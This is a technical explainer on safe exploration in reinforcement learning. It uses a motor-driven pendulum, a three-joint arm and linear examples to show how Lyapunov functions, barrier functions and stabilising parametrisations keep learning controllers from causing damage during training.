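# Stability Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning Controllers and the Safety of Exploration

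## Background: trial and error, stability and safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program acts, observes the result and the penalty it incurred, and adjusts its behaviour to reduce the total penalty. Researchers have used it to play backgammon, schedule factory jobs, dispatch elevators and, more recently, control robots. In a game or a simulator, a bad try wastes only computing time. On a physical machine, it can bend a joint, burn out a motor or hurt a bystander. The learner still needs some bad tries, because it finds out which actions are bad partly by taking them. Research on how to let machines learn this way without doing damage is called safe exploration.

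Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping machines and processes on course, starts from equations rather than trial and error. An engineer writes down the equations of the system, designs a controller, and proves that the system will settle where it should. The proof usually relies on a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its target. A designer who has such a function can restrict a learner to actions that make the quantity fall, so that even random exploration brings the system closer to the target. Other methods let the learner choose freely but override actions that look dangerous, or limit how much harm it may do. All these methods use a few terms from reinforcement learning and control theory, which one small machine is enough to introduce.

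### A pendulum with a weak motor

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained learners on a simulated pendulum, a rigid rod with a weight at its end and a motor at its pivot. The rod starts hanging still, and the task is to swing it up and bring it to rest with the weight on top as quickly as possible. In units where length, mass and gravity all equal 1, holding the rod horizontal takes a torque of 1, but the motor delivers at most 0.225. With a steady push, it can hold the rod only about 13 degrees from hanging, so it has to rock the rod back and forth to build up enough energy to reach the top.

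The *state* of the pendulum consists of two numbers, the angle θ, measured from upright, and the angular velocity ω. Together with the motor's torque u they fix everything that happens next, through the equation

dω/dt = sin θ + u,

in which the sine is the pull of gravity. An *action* is whatever the learner may choose to do in a state. Here it chooses once a second and then commits the motor for that second. In the version of the experiment with the least built-in knowledge it had three actions: full torque one way, full torque the other way, or a standard balancing law that works only close to upright. Perkins and Barto added the balancing law because two torques alone made it extremely difficult to hit the goal, a tiny region in which angle and velocity together lie within 0.01 of upright and still.

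Each second that passes carries a *cost* of 1 until the rod reaches the goal. A *policy*, or controller, is a rule that maps each state to an action, and the learner's job is to find the policy with the lowest total cost. Many problems also use a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step shrinks a future cost:

total cost = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

With γ = 1, the total for the pendulum is the time to the goal. With γ = 0.99, a crash 500 steps ahead counts for less than one percent of its full value. This discounting makes the mathematics easier, but it is a hazard when the learner needs to avoid the crash.

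To compare actions, the learner estimates how expensive the future will be. The *value function* J(s) is the total cost to expect from state s onward under a given policy. Its close relative Q(s, a) is the total cost to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A learner with good estimates of Q needs no model of the pendulum at all, since it can just pick the action with the lowest estimate. It gets the estimates from experience. After taking action a in state s, paying a cost c, arriving in s′ and choosing a′ there, it corrects its old estimate a little in the direction of what it has just seen:

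Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [c + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where η sets the size of the correction. The algorithm is called Sarsa, after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Perkins and Barto used a variant that also passes part of each correction back to the states and actions that came before.

A learner that always took the action with the lowest estimate would never correct wrong estimates of the other actions. It has to *explore* by taking actions that its current policy does not rate best. The simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action at each step with a small probability ε. Perkins and Barto set ε to 0.1, so a twenty-second trial contained about two random actions. Epsilon-greedy chooses the random action without regard to its effects, so full torque in the wrong direction is as likely as any other choice.

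### Harm while learning

A *trial* begins in the starting state and ends when the rod reaches the goal or time runs out. The time limit here was 900 seconds, about fifty times as long as the task requires. In a learning trial, the learner explores and updates its estimates. In a test trial, it follows its current policy without exploring or updating. Perkins and Barto alternated learning and test trials, with 20,000 learning trials in each of 25 independent runs.

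The learner described above eventually performed very well, taking 18.7 seconds on average to bring the rod to rest upright over the last thousand test trials. Its first ten learning trials took 317 seconds on average, and in 11.6 percent of them the rod did not reach the goal before the cut-off. Some of the learners with little built-in knowledge also developed policies that spun the rod faster and faster. Perkins and Barto had to cap the velocity in the simulator at 6, whereas on a real rig the bearing would have limited the speed.

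Some problems occur only while a controller is learning. Its initial estimates are worthless, random actions disrupt trials that would have gone well, and updates can make the policy worse, since many algorithms do not improve steadily from one trial to the next. Once learning stops, the engineer can test one fixed policy in a simulator or on a padded test stand as often as needed before anyone relies on it. During learning, the policy may change after it passes a test. Even with a fixed policy, Perkins and Barto point out, one may not know whether it behaves well in every possible situation, and for some versions of that question no general procedure can give an answer.

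Exploration can also help a learner. In the first ten test trials, with random actions switched off, the same learner reached the goal in only 50.4 percent of trials, against 88.4 percent in its learning trials. A likely reason is that a poor policy without randomness can repeat the same loop forever, for instance by pushing constantly one way, while an occasional random action breaks the loop. Randomness can therefore help a bad policy on a pendulum, where no single second of torque does lasting damage, but it would not help near a staircase, where one wrong move could.

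Recent work on larger simulated robots also finds unsafe behaviour during training that final scores don't show. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to move without exceeding a speed limit. Each moment above the limit added to a running total, which was supposed to stay under 25 per episode. They followed four methods through training, all designed to respect such a threshold, and by the end all four did. During training, however, three of them exceeded it, one by more than 25 on average, and the fourth barely learned to move. In two navigation tasks, every method noticeably exceeded the threshold during training, because a learner must discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

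Whether unsafe exploration matters depends on where training takes place. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states, "A robot that learns quickly by repeatedly crashing during training is not acceptable." *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, notes that exploration can damage objects or hardware before a reliable policy emerges. In simulation, crashes cause no physical damage and provide training data. The methods that matter most for safety are therefore those for learners that train, or continue to train, on the machine itself.

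Three measures capture what goes on before the final policy exists.

One is the time spent in the first trials, when the learner knows little and has not yet produced any benefit. Perkins and Barto averaged over the first ten trials, which gives the 317 seconds above.

Another is recovery after a bad action, meaning the extra time the system needs to get back on course. Experimenters seldom report it directly, but the pendulum figures allow a rough estimate. Late in training, the learner took 22.3 seconds in learning trials and 18.7 in test trials. Most of the learning was over by then, so the updates themselves can account for little of the 3.6-second difference. It comes mostly from the two or so random actions per trial, so each one added a small delay of under two seconds. A walking robot that steps off a ledge cannot recover, so its delay has no upper limit.

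The last measure is worst-case trial cost, the highest cost of any single trial. An average doesn't show this. Some trials of the pendulum learner with the least built-in knowledge reached the 900-second limit during both learning and testing, so its true worst case is unknown. For a machine that can break, whether anyone may switch the learner on often depends on this measure.

### Stability

Control engineers start from the *equilibrium*, a state in which the system stays if nothing disturbs it. With its motor off, the pendulum has two equilibria, hanging straight down and balancing straight up. The definitions of stability distinguish between them, and *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), the notes to a course at MIT, presents these definitions for the same pendulum.

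An equilibrium is *stable* if, for every positive distance ε, there is a positive distance δ such that a system starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it for all time. The bottom position of a frictionless pendulum is stable because a light tap makes it swing forever in a small arc, and a lighter tap makes the arc smaller. The upright position is unstable because even the slightest tap sends the rod all the way round.

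An equilibrium is *asymptotically stable* if it is stable and the system converges to it over time. Friction makes a pendulum's hanging position asymptotically stable because the swings die out.

A controller can satisfy one half of that definition without the other. Tedrake describes a swing-up law that drives the pendulum toward upright from practically every starting state. The law converges but is not stable, because a small disturbance at the top can send the rod through another full circle before it returns. To balance the rod, an engineer has to switch to a second law near the top. From here on, a *stabilising controller* is one that brings the system to a target state or region and keeps it there.

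Few controllers manage this from every starting point. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which a given controller reaches the target. A one-dimensional system that Tedrake works through makes the idea concrete. Let the state x change according to

dx/dt = −x + x³.

Near zero the first term dominates and pulls x back to zero. Beyond 1 or −1 the cubic term dominates and pushes x further from zero. The region of attraction of zero is the interval between −1 and 1, so a controller that appears to work from x = 0.9 will fail from x = 1.1.

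The pendulum's balancing law also has a region of attraction, but it is small. If the rod is at rest more than about 13 degrees from upright, gravity exerts a torque greater than 0.225, which the motor cannot counter, so the rod falls and has to swing up again. Nearly all of the pendulum's states lie outside this region, which makes the task hard to learn, because the learner gets no sign that the region exists until it finds a way to reach it.

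### Lyapunov functions and the pendulum's energy

Aleksandr Lyapunov's method can prove that a system is stable without solving its equations. Most systems' equations cannot be solved explicitly, and even the simple pendulum has no solution in elementary functions. The method requires a function L of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in some region around it, and always decreasing as the system moves. If such a function exists, the target is asymptotically stable, because L can only fall, cannot fall below zero, and can stop falling only at the target. If L merely never increases, the same argument proves stability but not convergence to the target.

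A learner acts in steps, so the step-by-step version of the stability condition applies. In this version, L must decrease from one step to the next by an amount that grows with the distance from the target, according to the tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026).

For a pendulum with friction and no motor, the natural candidate for a Lyapunov function is mechanical energy, which friction reduces whenever the rod moves. At the top of each swing the velocity is zero, so for an instant the energy stops falling. Unless the rod is at an equilibrium, it starts to move again at once and the energy continues to fall.

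A Lyapunov function also gives an estimate of the region of attraction. If L falls everywhere except at the target within the set of states where L is at most some number ρ, the system can never leave that set, because leaving would require L to rise. In Tedrake's one-dimensional example, L = ½x² changes at the rate −x² + x⁴, which is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except zero, so the estimate covers the whole interval. In general, it covers only part of the true region. Finding L is the hard part, which Tedrake counts among the main limitations of the approach, and no method works for every system.

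A Lyapunov function resembles the value function in reinforcement learning. If a policy reaches the pendulum's goal as fast as possible, its expected remaining cost drops by one every second until it reaches zero, so the optimal value function is a Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function need not be a value function, because a value function must fall at exactly the rate at which cost accrues, while a Lyapunov function may fall at any rate. This freedom makes Lyapunov functions useful, since someone who knows very little about the best way to do a task may still know a quantity that has to decrease.

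So far the system has run by itself, or under one fixed controller. A *control Lyapunov function* extends the idea to a system whose actions are still open. It is an energy-like function that some available action can decrease from every state outside the target. In the notation of Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, at every such state there must be an action u with

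dL/dt ≤ −κ(L),

where κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. The definition asks only that a suitable action exists. It usually singles out a whole set of them, and any controller that always picks from this set, and varies smoothly enough with the state, will bring the system to the target. A learner could be such a controller, and its *descent constraint* would be the rule that every action open to it must decrease L.

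For the pendulum with a motor the physics nearly supplies the function. Its mechanical energy is

E = 1 + cos θ + ½ω².

The first two terms measure height, and the last measures motion. Hanging at rest, the rod has cos θ = −1 and ω = 0, so E = 0. Upright at rest, it has E = 2. Other states also have energy 2, such as a rod passing through the bottom at a speed of 2. If the motor switches off in any of these states, the energy stays at 2 and the rod rises toward the top, slowing as it goes. It never quite reaches the top, but it enters the small goal region in finite time. Swinging the rod up and bringing it to rest therefore reduces to giving it an energy of 2.

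How the motor changes the energy follows from differentiating E and putting in the equation of motion:

dE/dt = −ω sin θ + ω (sin θ + u) = ωu.

Gravity cancels out of the rate of change of the rod's energy E, leaving angular velocity times torque. Torque in the direction of motion therefore adds energy, torque against it removes energy, and zero torque leaves the energy unchanged. The function L = 2 − E starts at 2, when the rod hangs still, and reaches zero when the rod has the target energy. Pushing the rod in the direction it is already moving lowers L, so this requires no knowledge of the optimal way to swing it.

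By this formula, the motor adds at most 0.225 units of energy per radian the rod covers. A single push from bottom to top covers half a turn, or 3.14 radians, and so adds at most 0.71 of the 2 units the rod needs to stand up. The rod must therefore rock back and forth, covering at least 2 / 0.225 = 8.9 radians, or nearly one and a half turns. The formula also limits how much energy a bad action can remove. As long as the energy is at most 2, the speed is at most 2, so a full second of torque in the wrong direction removes at most 0.45 units.

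At the end of each swing, ω is zero and no torque can change the energy, so L is not strictly a control Lyapunov function. The energy still rises over a whole second, provided the control law avoids positions where the motor and gravity balance and the rod could stall. One such law applies full torque in the direction of motion until the energy reaches 2, then applies none. It takes 24.83 seconds in Perkins and Barto's simulation, while the learner takes 18.7 seconds, so a control law based on an energy function can be guaranteed to reach the goal without being the fastest.

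### Safety

Stability concerns where a system ends up, while safety concerns where it goes in the meantime. Ames and colleagues trace the distinction to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced safety as a property of programs in 1977. A safety property holds if bad things never happen, and a liveness property holds if good things eventually happen. Asymptotic stability is a kind of liveness property. Ames and colleagues judge that control theory has given safety much less attention than stability.

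Engineers state a safety requirement by choosing a *safe set* of states that the system must not leave. They usually describe this set by a function h that is positive inside it, zero on its edge and negative outside. The controlled system is safe if every run that starts in the set never leaves it. In the 1940s, Nagumo showed that, given some regularity of h, a system stays in the set exactly when h is not decreasing at any point on the edge as the system moves.

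A test that applies only at the edge is awkward in practice, since a controller needs some warning. A *barrier function* extends the condition inward. In the form that Ames and colleagues use, some available action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

at every state, where α is again an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the set h may drop quickly. Closer to the edge the permitted rate shrinks, and at the edge it reaches zero. The condition leaves the controller free wherever freedom is harmless, and this makes it a natural tool for correcting a learner's actions.

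The pendulum's energy can also define a barrier function. Suppose the bearing cannot withstand high speeds, and let the safe set contain all states with energy at most 2.5. Then h = 2.5 − E, and the barrier condition becomes ωu ≤ α(2.5 − E). With α(h) = h, a rod with an energy of 2.4 may gain energy at a rate of at most 0.1, and a rod at 2.5 may gain none. Switching the motor off satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set, so a permitted action always exists. Under this rule the speed can never exceed √5, about 2.24, whatever the learner tries.

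Schoellig and colleagues stress that some states satisfy every constraint and still lead to a violation that no action can prevent. For example, a wall could stand beside the pendulum so that the rod touches it when horizontal. If the rod is five degrees short of the wall and rising toward it at a speed of 1, its kinetic energy is 0.5. Over those five degrees the motor can remove only 0.02 and gravity less than 0.09, so the rod will hit the wall. A safe set must exclude such states, and identifying them is most of the work of building it.

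Stability and safety can each hold without the other. For example, a pendulum with its motor off and a little friction has the hanging position as its target. The rod is released 40 degrees to the left of the bottom, and there is a wall 20 degrees to the right. The target is asymptotically stable and the energy goes down throughout, yet the rod hits the wall on its first swing. The energy, which is the Lyapunov function here, already shows the danger at release, because it is 0.23 and the rod needs only 0.06 to reach the wall. If the rod were released from 15 degrees, its energy would be 0.03, and the same function would prove that it never reaches the wall. A proof of stability also proves safety only when every state with no more energy than the starting state is safe.

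Sometimes no controller can both complete the task and stay safe. In a successful swing-up of the motor-driven pendulum, the last climb begins where the rod turned round on the other side. From there to the top, the motor can add energy of at most 0.225 times the angle covered. For the total energy to reach the 2 needed at the top, the turning point must have been at least 87 degrees from the bottom. A successful run therefore rises to nearly horizontal on one side and then goes all the way up the other. With a wall 60 degrees from the bottom on either side, no policy, learned or designed, can reach the top without hitting the wall.

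A controller can also be safe but never reach its goal. A pendulum with its motor off, for example, stays within any energy cap but hangs straight down forever. This can also happen in controllers designed to reach a goal safely. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, studied controllers that combine a control Lyapunov function, to reach the goal, with a barrier function, to avoid an obstacle. They proved that the combination can create new equilibria, particularly on the edge of the unsafe set, and gave conditions under which these are asymptotically stable. Such equilibria can appear even with linear dynamics and a single convex obstacle. A vehicle whose goal lies straight behind a pillar, for instance, might drive up to the pillar and stop, then return to the same spot if pushed slightly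 aside.

Reis and colleagues proposed an extension that avoids such resting points on the boundary, and others have proposed further remedies. According to *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024), one method of breaking the deadlock relaxes the safety constraint and can let the system leave the safe set if it is stuck on the boundary, while another removes the unwanted resting points inside the set but, in general, only some of those on its boundary.

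## Restricting the learner to actions that all stabilise the system

The pendulum learner described above could push the rod the wrong way at any moment, so a trial might never end. Perkins and Barto prevent this by having a designer write several control laws, each of which lowers a Lyapunov function from every state outside the target. The learner chooses only which law runs the motor for the next second. The function decreases even if the learner chooses badly or at random, so the learning algorithm can be anything.

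*Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto, 2000) had proposed this two years earlier, along with two looser arrangements described below. Control engineers had known since at least 1960 that a system can usually descend on a Lyapunov function in more than one way, and that designers can use this freedom to pursue other aims, such as a lower cost. The new step was to leave the choice to a learner whose behaviour is not guaranteed, and to prove that the system still reaches its target.

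### Two theorems

Let T be the target set, let L be a function that is positive everywhere outside T, and let D be a fixed positive number. Suppose that from every state outside T, every available action leads either into T or to a state where L is lower by at least D. Then from any starting state s outside T, the system enters T within L(s)/D steps, rounded up.

To prove this, let k be that number of steps, and suppose the system takes k steps without entering T. Each step lowers L by at least D, so L is now at most L(s) − kD, which is zero or less. But L is positive everywhere outside T, so the system must have entered T within k steps.

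This argument holds however the learner picks its actions. It covers a learner whose initial estimates are worthless, one that explores at random, and one whose estimates diverge, as can happen when an algorithm such as Q-learning approximates its values.

For the pendulum, L = 2 − E, and T is the set of states with energy 2, from which the rod coasts to the top with the motor off. A rod hanging at rest has L = 2, so if every action added at least 0.1 units of energy, the theorem would give 2/0.1 = 20 steps, or 20 seconds, before coasting begins. Because L never rises, the rod's energy stays at or below 2 on the way, so the descent constraint also keeps the rod from swinging dangerously fast.

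The figure of 0.1 is only an illustration, and it is too high. When the rod starts from rest at the bottom, one second of full torque turns it through about 0.10 radians, which adds 0.225 × 0.10, or about 0.023 units of energy. Perkins and Barto also gave their learner a law with half the torque, which adds only about 0.006 in the first second. D must hold for the worst action in the worst state, so for this pair of laws it cannot exceed 0.006, and the theorem's time limit is at least 344 seconds. The rod gains energy much faster once it is swinging, and the longest trial with these laws took about 35 seconds. The theorem is useful for ruling out endless trials, but its time limit is usually far too long to predict how long a trial will take.

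Requiring every action to lower L is too strict for some problems, because random disturbances may raise L or the designer may want to give the learner more freedom. The second theorem covers these cases. It assumes that L never exceeds some number U outside T, and that at every step, whatever has happened before, the learner has a probability of at least q of picking a suitable action, meaning one that has a probability of at least p of entering T or lowering L by D. Then the system eventually enters T with probability one, and the probability that it is still outside falls exponentially with the number of steps.

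To prove this, let n be U/D, rounded up. If n steps in a row all lower L by D, the system must have entered T, by the earlier argument. The probability of such a run is at least (pq)ⁿ, which may be tiny but is positive. The probability that a block of n steps contains no such run is therefore at most 1 − (pq)ⁿ, and the probability that none of m blocks contains one is at most (1 − (pq)ⁿ)ᵐ, which goes to zero as m grows.

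Perkins and Barto apply this theorem to a learner with four actions: the two energy-raising laws and constant full torque in either direction. The learner explores at a rate of 0.1, and they set q = 0.1 and p = 1. That value of q is too high. Exploration picks each action with equal probability, and only two of the four are certain to raise the energy, so it guarantees a suitable action with probability 0.05. When it is not exploring, the learner follows its own estimates, which may favour constant torque indefinitely. Perkins and Barto set q = 0.1 again for their robot arm, although they say that only one of its five laws always lowers L, which would make the figure 0.02.

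The correction doesn't change the conclusion, since any positive q will do, but the theorem guarantees very little in practice. With D = 0.1, the system is certain to reach the target only after 20 suitable actions in a row, and the chance of that in any block of 20 seconds is at least 0.05²⁰, about 10⁻²⁶. If that were the true chance, the average wait would be several billion times the age of the universe. With q = 0.1, the chance would be about a million times higher but still too low to be useful. The bound is so low because the proof doesn't account for partial progress, as if one bad second could undo everything before it. In the experiment, no learning trial lasted longer than 81 seconds.

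Test trials have no exploration, so q drops to zero for this learner and the theorem no longer guarantees that it reaches the goal. For example, a policy that always pushes the same way sends the rod round a closed cycle that never reaches an energy of 2. The rod's energy is still capped, and the rod still coasts to the top if its energy ever reaches 2.

### Laws that raise the pendulum's energy

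Both theorems need actions that lower L by a fixed minimum amount. The natural rule for the pendulum, pushing as hard as possible in the direction of motion, does not meet this requirement. The energy never falls under this rule, but the rod can stall where the torque exactly balances gravity, about 13 degrees from hanging or from upright.

The rod can climb towards the top under full torque with just enough speed to keep approaching the balance point 13 degrees short of upright without ever reaching it. Its energy then approaches 1.974 and never reaches 2. Very few runs have exactly this speed, but runs close to it can stay near the balance point for arbitrarily long, so no fixed D covers them all. Near the bottom, a rod at rest 13 degrees from hanging, with the motor pushing outwards, does not move at all.

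*Modified energy ascent*, the law that Perkins and Barto use instead, pushes in the direction of motion with a set torque w, but cuts the torque to w/2 when the rod is moving slowly near a point where w balances gravity. For the full-strength law, this exception covers angles between about 10 and 16 degrees from the vertical, at speeds below 0.1. Half the torque would balance gravity at 6.5 degrees, outside that band, so within the band gravity is clearly stronger than the motor. The rod stops, then speeds up on the way down as the motor pushes in the new direction. If the rod is at rest, the law pushes the way gravity is pulling.

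This change is enough to guarantee a minimum gain. Since the torque always points along the motion, the energy gained in a second equals the torque times the angle the rod covers, so the gain can be close to zero only if the rod barely moves. Perkins and colleagues rule this out in the 2000 report by keeping the acceleration away from zero. If the acceleration is at least a, the speed can stay below v for at most 2v/a seconds, the time it takes to go from v in one direction to v in the other. If v is small enough, the rod therefore moves at v or faster for part of every second. The energy gained in that part has a positive minimum, whatever state the rod started the second in.

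The learner in the most restricted experiment chose between modified energy ascent at full strength and at half strength. Both add energy, but gravity turns the rod round sooner at the end of a swing when the push is weaker. Pushing against the motion just before the turn works even better. The rod is hardly moving there, so the push removes almost no energy, and it gets the rod back sooner to the fast part of the swing, where the motor can do the most work. The descent constraint rules out this push because it briefly lowers the energy, so the learner cannot find the fastest way up.

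Perkins and Barto used a different design for a pendulum whose position suffers constant random jolts, where the task is to keep the rod within about 30 degrees of upright for as much of the time as possible. The learner's three control laws behave identically outside that region. They add energy when the pendulum has less than 2 units and brake in proportion to the excess when it has more, so that the rod reaches the top slowly enough to catch. Inside the region, one law applies full torque in one direction, another applies full torque in the other direction, and the third applies none, so the learner only has to learn how to balance. The formal guarantee adds nothing in this task, because the jolts alone would eventually carry the rod into the region under any controller, but the laws return it there much faster.

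### Laws for a robot arm

A pendulum has a ready-made energy function. For most machines the designer has to construct one, and Perkins and Barto show how to do it for a simulated arm with three joints. The task is to bring the arm to rest stretched out horizontally, and its state consists of three joint angles and three angular velocities. Constant torques were virtually useless as actions, since three joints that each need a range of torques would require an unmanageable number of them. The arm's motion follows

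acceleration = H⁻¹(τ − V − G),

where τ stands for the motor torques, H for the arm's inertia, V for the forces that depend on velocity and G for gravity.

The first step is *feedback linearisation*, which uses the motors to cancel the complicated terms in the arm's equation of motion. If the controller sets τ = Hu + V + G, the equation reduces to acceleration = u, so each of the three joints accelerates as commanded, independently of the others.

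The next step is to choose u with a *linear-quadratic regulator*. This standard method finds the law that minimises a running total of squared distance from the target plus squared effort. For a linear system, the best law is a fixed multiple of the state, and the cost still to come is a quadratic function of the state. The base law for the arm puts a weight of 1 on squared angle, 0.01 on squared velocity and 1 on squared effort. For one joint at angle θ from its target, moving at velocity ω, the solution is

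u = −θ − 1.418ω,

L = 1.418θ² + 2θω + 1.418ω².

Under this law L falls at the rate θ² + 0.01ω² + u², which is the joint's current cost. This rate is positive everywhere except at the target, so L is a Lyapunov function, and summing L over the three joints gives a Lyapunov function for the whole arm. L falls at a rate of about 1.4 times its current value per second.

A single control law would leave the learner no choice of action, so Perkins and Barto added four more. One penalises distance more heavily and moves the arm faster, while another penalises effort more heavily and moves it more gently. The other two drive the arm toward postures 90 degrees away from the goal, with the outer links folded in. Folding reduces the arm's inertia around the shoulder, so the shoulder motor can swing it with little torque. On their own, these two laws never bring the arm to the goal, and near the goal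 they raise L by pulling the arm away.

To make the extra laws safe, Perkins and Barto put each one in a wrapper that continuously checks its command. The command goes through if L is at least 0.1 and the command makes L fall by at least 0.1 per second. Otherwise the wrapper substitutes the base law's command. The learner can use the folding trick as long as it brings the arm closer to the goal, as measured by L, and the base law takes over when it no longer does.

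These numbers limit how long a trial can last, whatever actions the learner chooses. L is at most 21 at the arm's starting positions and falls by at least 0.1 per second while it is above 0.1, so it reaches 0.1 within 209 seconds. The base law then brings the arm into the goal region in under six seconds. A trial therefore lasts at most about 215 seconds, provided the arm follows the equations exactly. If the joints are subject to random disturbances, each second still has some probability of lowering L by a fixed amount, and the second theorem applies.

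The arm's control laws have a weakness that the learner can only partly correct. Feedback linearisation uses torque to cancel the arm's natural dynamics instead of exploiting them, and is known for producing slow, wasteful movements. The regulator makes this worse because it penalises u, which is only part of the torque. Perkins and Barto therefore penalise the learner for the actual torque beyond what is needed to hold the arm up, which rewards it for switching between laws in ways that use the arm's own momentum.

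### How much freedom to give the learner

The two looser arrangements in the 2000 report mix the learner with a trusted stabilising law, which for the pendulum is modified energy ascent. At each step, a random draw with fixed probabilities determines whether the learner or the stabilising law controls the system.

In the strictest arrangement, the learner is always in control, and every action available to it must lower L by at least D. In a more permissive one, the learner may keep L level but not raise it, and the stabilising law takes over at random steps to make sure that L goes down. In the least restrictive, the learner may take any action, and the stabilising law still takes over at random steps.

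Perkins and colleagues compared the three arrangements by assuming that the learner acts as unhelpfully as each one allows. Here n is the number of descending steps that guarantee arrival, 20 in the illustration above, and s is the probability that the stabilising law chooses the action at a given step. The strictest arrangement guarantees arrival within n steps. If the learner may not raise L, no progress is lost, so the stabilising law needs n turns in total, which takes n/s steps on average. If the learner may do anything, it may undo all progress whenever it acts, so the stabilising law needs n turns in a row, which takes (1 − sⁿ)/(sⁿ(1 − s)) steps on average.

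Average number of steps to the target with the least helpful learner, for n = 20:

| Learner's share of steps | Every action lowers L | Learner may not raise L | Learner may do anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | does not apply | 25 | 429 |
| 50% | does not apply | 40 | 2.1 million |
| 99% | does not apply | 2,000 | about 10⁴⁰ |
| 100% | 20 at most | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Forbidding the learner to raise L limits its choice of actions but greatly improves the worst case. The last column is too pessimistic for the pendulum, because one second of torque in the wrong direction cannot undo a whole swing-up. It is more accurate for a system in which one bad command can undo all the progress made so far, such as a vehicle that has almost parked.

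The rule against raising L also applies near the target, so this arrangement suits tasks where the aim is to stay there. With a free learner, the system can leave the target after reaching it, and the handovers guarantee only that the system will return. Perkins and colleagues therefore limit the freest arrangement to tasks that end on arrival.

The earlier four-action learner closely resembles the freest arrangement, but random exploration replaces the stabilising law and has a share of only 5 percent. In the 2000 experiments, as expected, the free learner had the worst start and the best final test performance. The report suggests raising the free learner's share towards 100 percent over successive trials, so that every trial keeps its guarantee while the limit on final performance gradually disappears. The guarantee also becomes weaker, because the worst-case time grows without limit as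 the share rises. The report adds that the handovers do not depend on learning, and that any promising but unproven controller could take the learner's place.

### Searching only among stabilising controllers

A learner given a list of five control laws can use only combinations of those laws. Control theory also lets it search a continuous space of controllers that all stabilise the system. For linear systems, the *Youla parametrisation*, which dates from the 1970s, provides such a space. An example whose state is a single number shows how it works.

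Take a system that grows by 20 percent per step if nobody intervenes, with x as its state, u as the command and w as a small unknown disturbance:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ + wₜ.

The law u = −0.7x stabilises the system, since x then halves at every step. The most direct way for a learner to try to improve on this law is to add a correction θx to the command, where θ is adjustable. Each step then multiplies x by 0.5 + θ instead of 0.5. If θ exceeds 0.5, the state grows without limit, and a single overlarge update can push θ past that value.

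The Youla approach feeds the correction with something else. The controller knows the equation, so at each step it can predict where the state should be and compare the prediction with the measurement. The difference is the disturbance of the step before, wₜ₋₁. If the learner adds θwₜ₋₁ to the command, the system becomes

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + θwₜ₋₁ + wₜ.

Because θ no longer multiplies the state, no value of θ can make the state grow by itself. Useful controllers are still possible. With θ = −0.5, the combination acts exactly like the law u = −1.2x, which removes the effect of each disturbance in one step.

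The general version replaces θw with the output of any stable system fed with the whole history of prediction errors. This system is usually called Q, and *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (2021) notes that it is unrelated to the action values of reinforcement learning. Every stable Q gives a stabilising controller, and every linear controller that stabilises the system corresponds to exactly one Q, so searching only over stable Qs excludes no stabilising linear controller. The search is also better behaved. For linear systems with random disturbances and a quadratic cost, *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) shows that a controller's extra cost is a quadratic function of its distance from the best Q, so the cost is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point. *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian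 Control* (2026) uses the same representation, a nominal controller plus a stable perturbation, to analyse direct policy search on these problems.

Random exploration does limited harm in this set-up. If the learner adds noise of size at most m to its commands in the example, the state stays within 2m of where it would have been, because the effect of each push halves at every step. But stability alone puts no limit on the learned part. With θ = 1000, the controller is still stable, yet a disturbance of 0.01 drives the state to 10 before it settles. The descent constraint of Perkins and Barto does better here because it keeps the system in states where L is no higher than at the start.

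Real machines are rarely linear. Neural versions of the method began with *Youla-REN* (2021), whose Q is a neural network that is stable for every setting of its weights, so ordinary gradient training can never produce an unstable controller. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out how far the guarantee extends for *contraction*, a strong form of stability in which any two runs with the same inputs converge exponentially. Given a suitable base controller, the construction yields all the controllers that achieve contraction, and no others, if the system is linear or if the controller measures the full state and has an exact model.

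Contraction can fail when the system is nonlinear and the controller has to estimate its state. Barbara and colleagues give a one-line example in which runs from different starting points settle on different paths under a constant unknown disturbance. The command cancels out of the prediction error in the linear case but not in their example, so the learned part reacts to its own output, creating a feedback loop that the theory assumes is absent. A weaker guarantee still holds, in which the state stays in a tube whose width is proportional to the disturbance.

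Barbara and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to act either on the prediction errors or directly on the measurements, which is the usual way to add a learned correction to an existing controller. The task was a linear system with noise whose best controller lies close to unstable ones. The network that acted on measurements passed through unstable policies during training and never came close to the best cost. Some of its policies looked stable over the 100 seconds of a training run but diverged in longer tests. The network that acted on prediction errors learned smoothly and stayed stable throughout. Both results come from simulations in which the model was correct. In another task, the mass of a balanced pole could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms, and keeping the stability guarantee also required limiting how strongly the learned part could react. *Learning Robust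 Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) applies the construction to aircraft, adding a freely chosen stable system to a flight controller that already works.

Computing a prediction error requires a model, which many reinforcement learning methods are designed to avoid. *MAD* (Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative for systems that are already stable or that an engineer has stabilised beforehand. It splits each command into a magnitude and a direction. An ordinary neural network that sees the state sets the direction without restriction, while a stable system generates the magnitude, which must fade away once disturbances stop. If nothing is known about the model, the magnitude can only follow a preset fading schedule, say 2 at the first step and 10 percent less at each one after. The total effort in a run then can't exceed 20 units, and because the system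 settles when left alone, it eventually settles whatever the network does. The weakness of this case is that little effort remains to counter a disturbance that arrives late.
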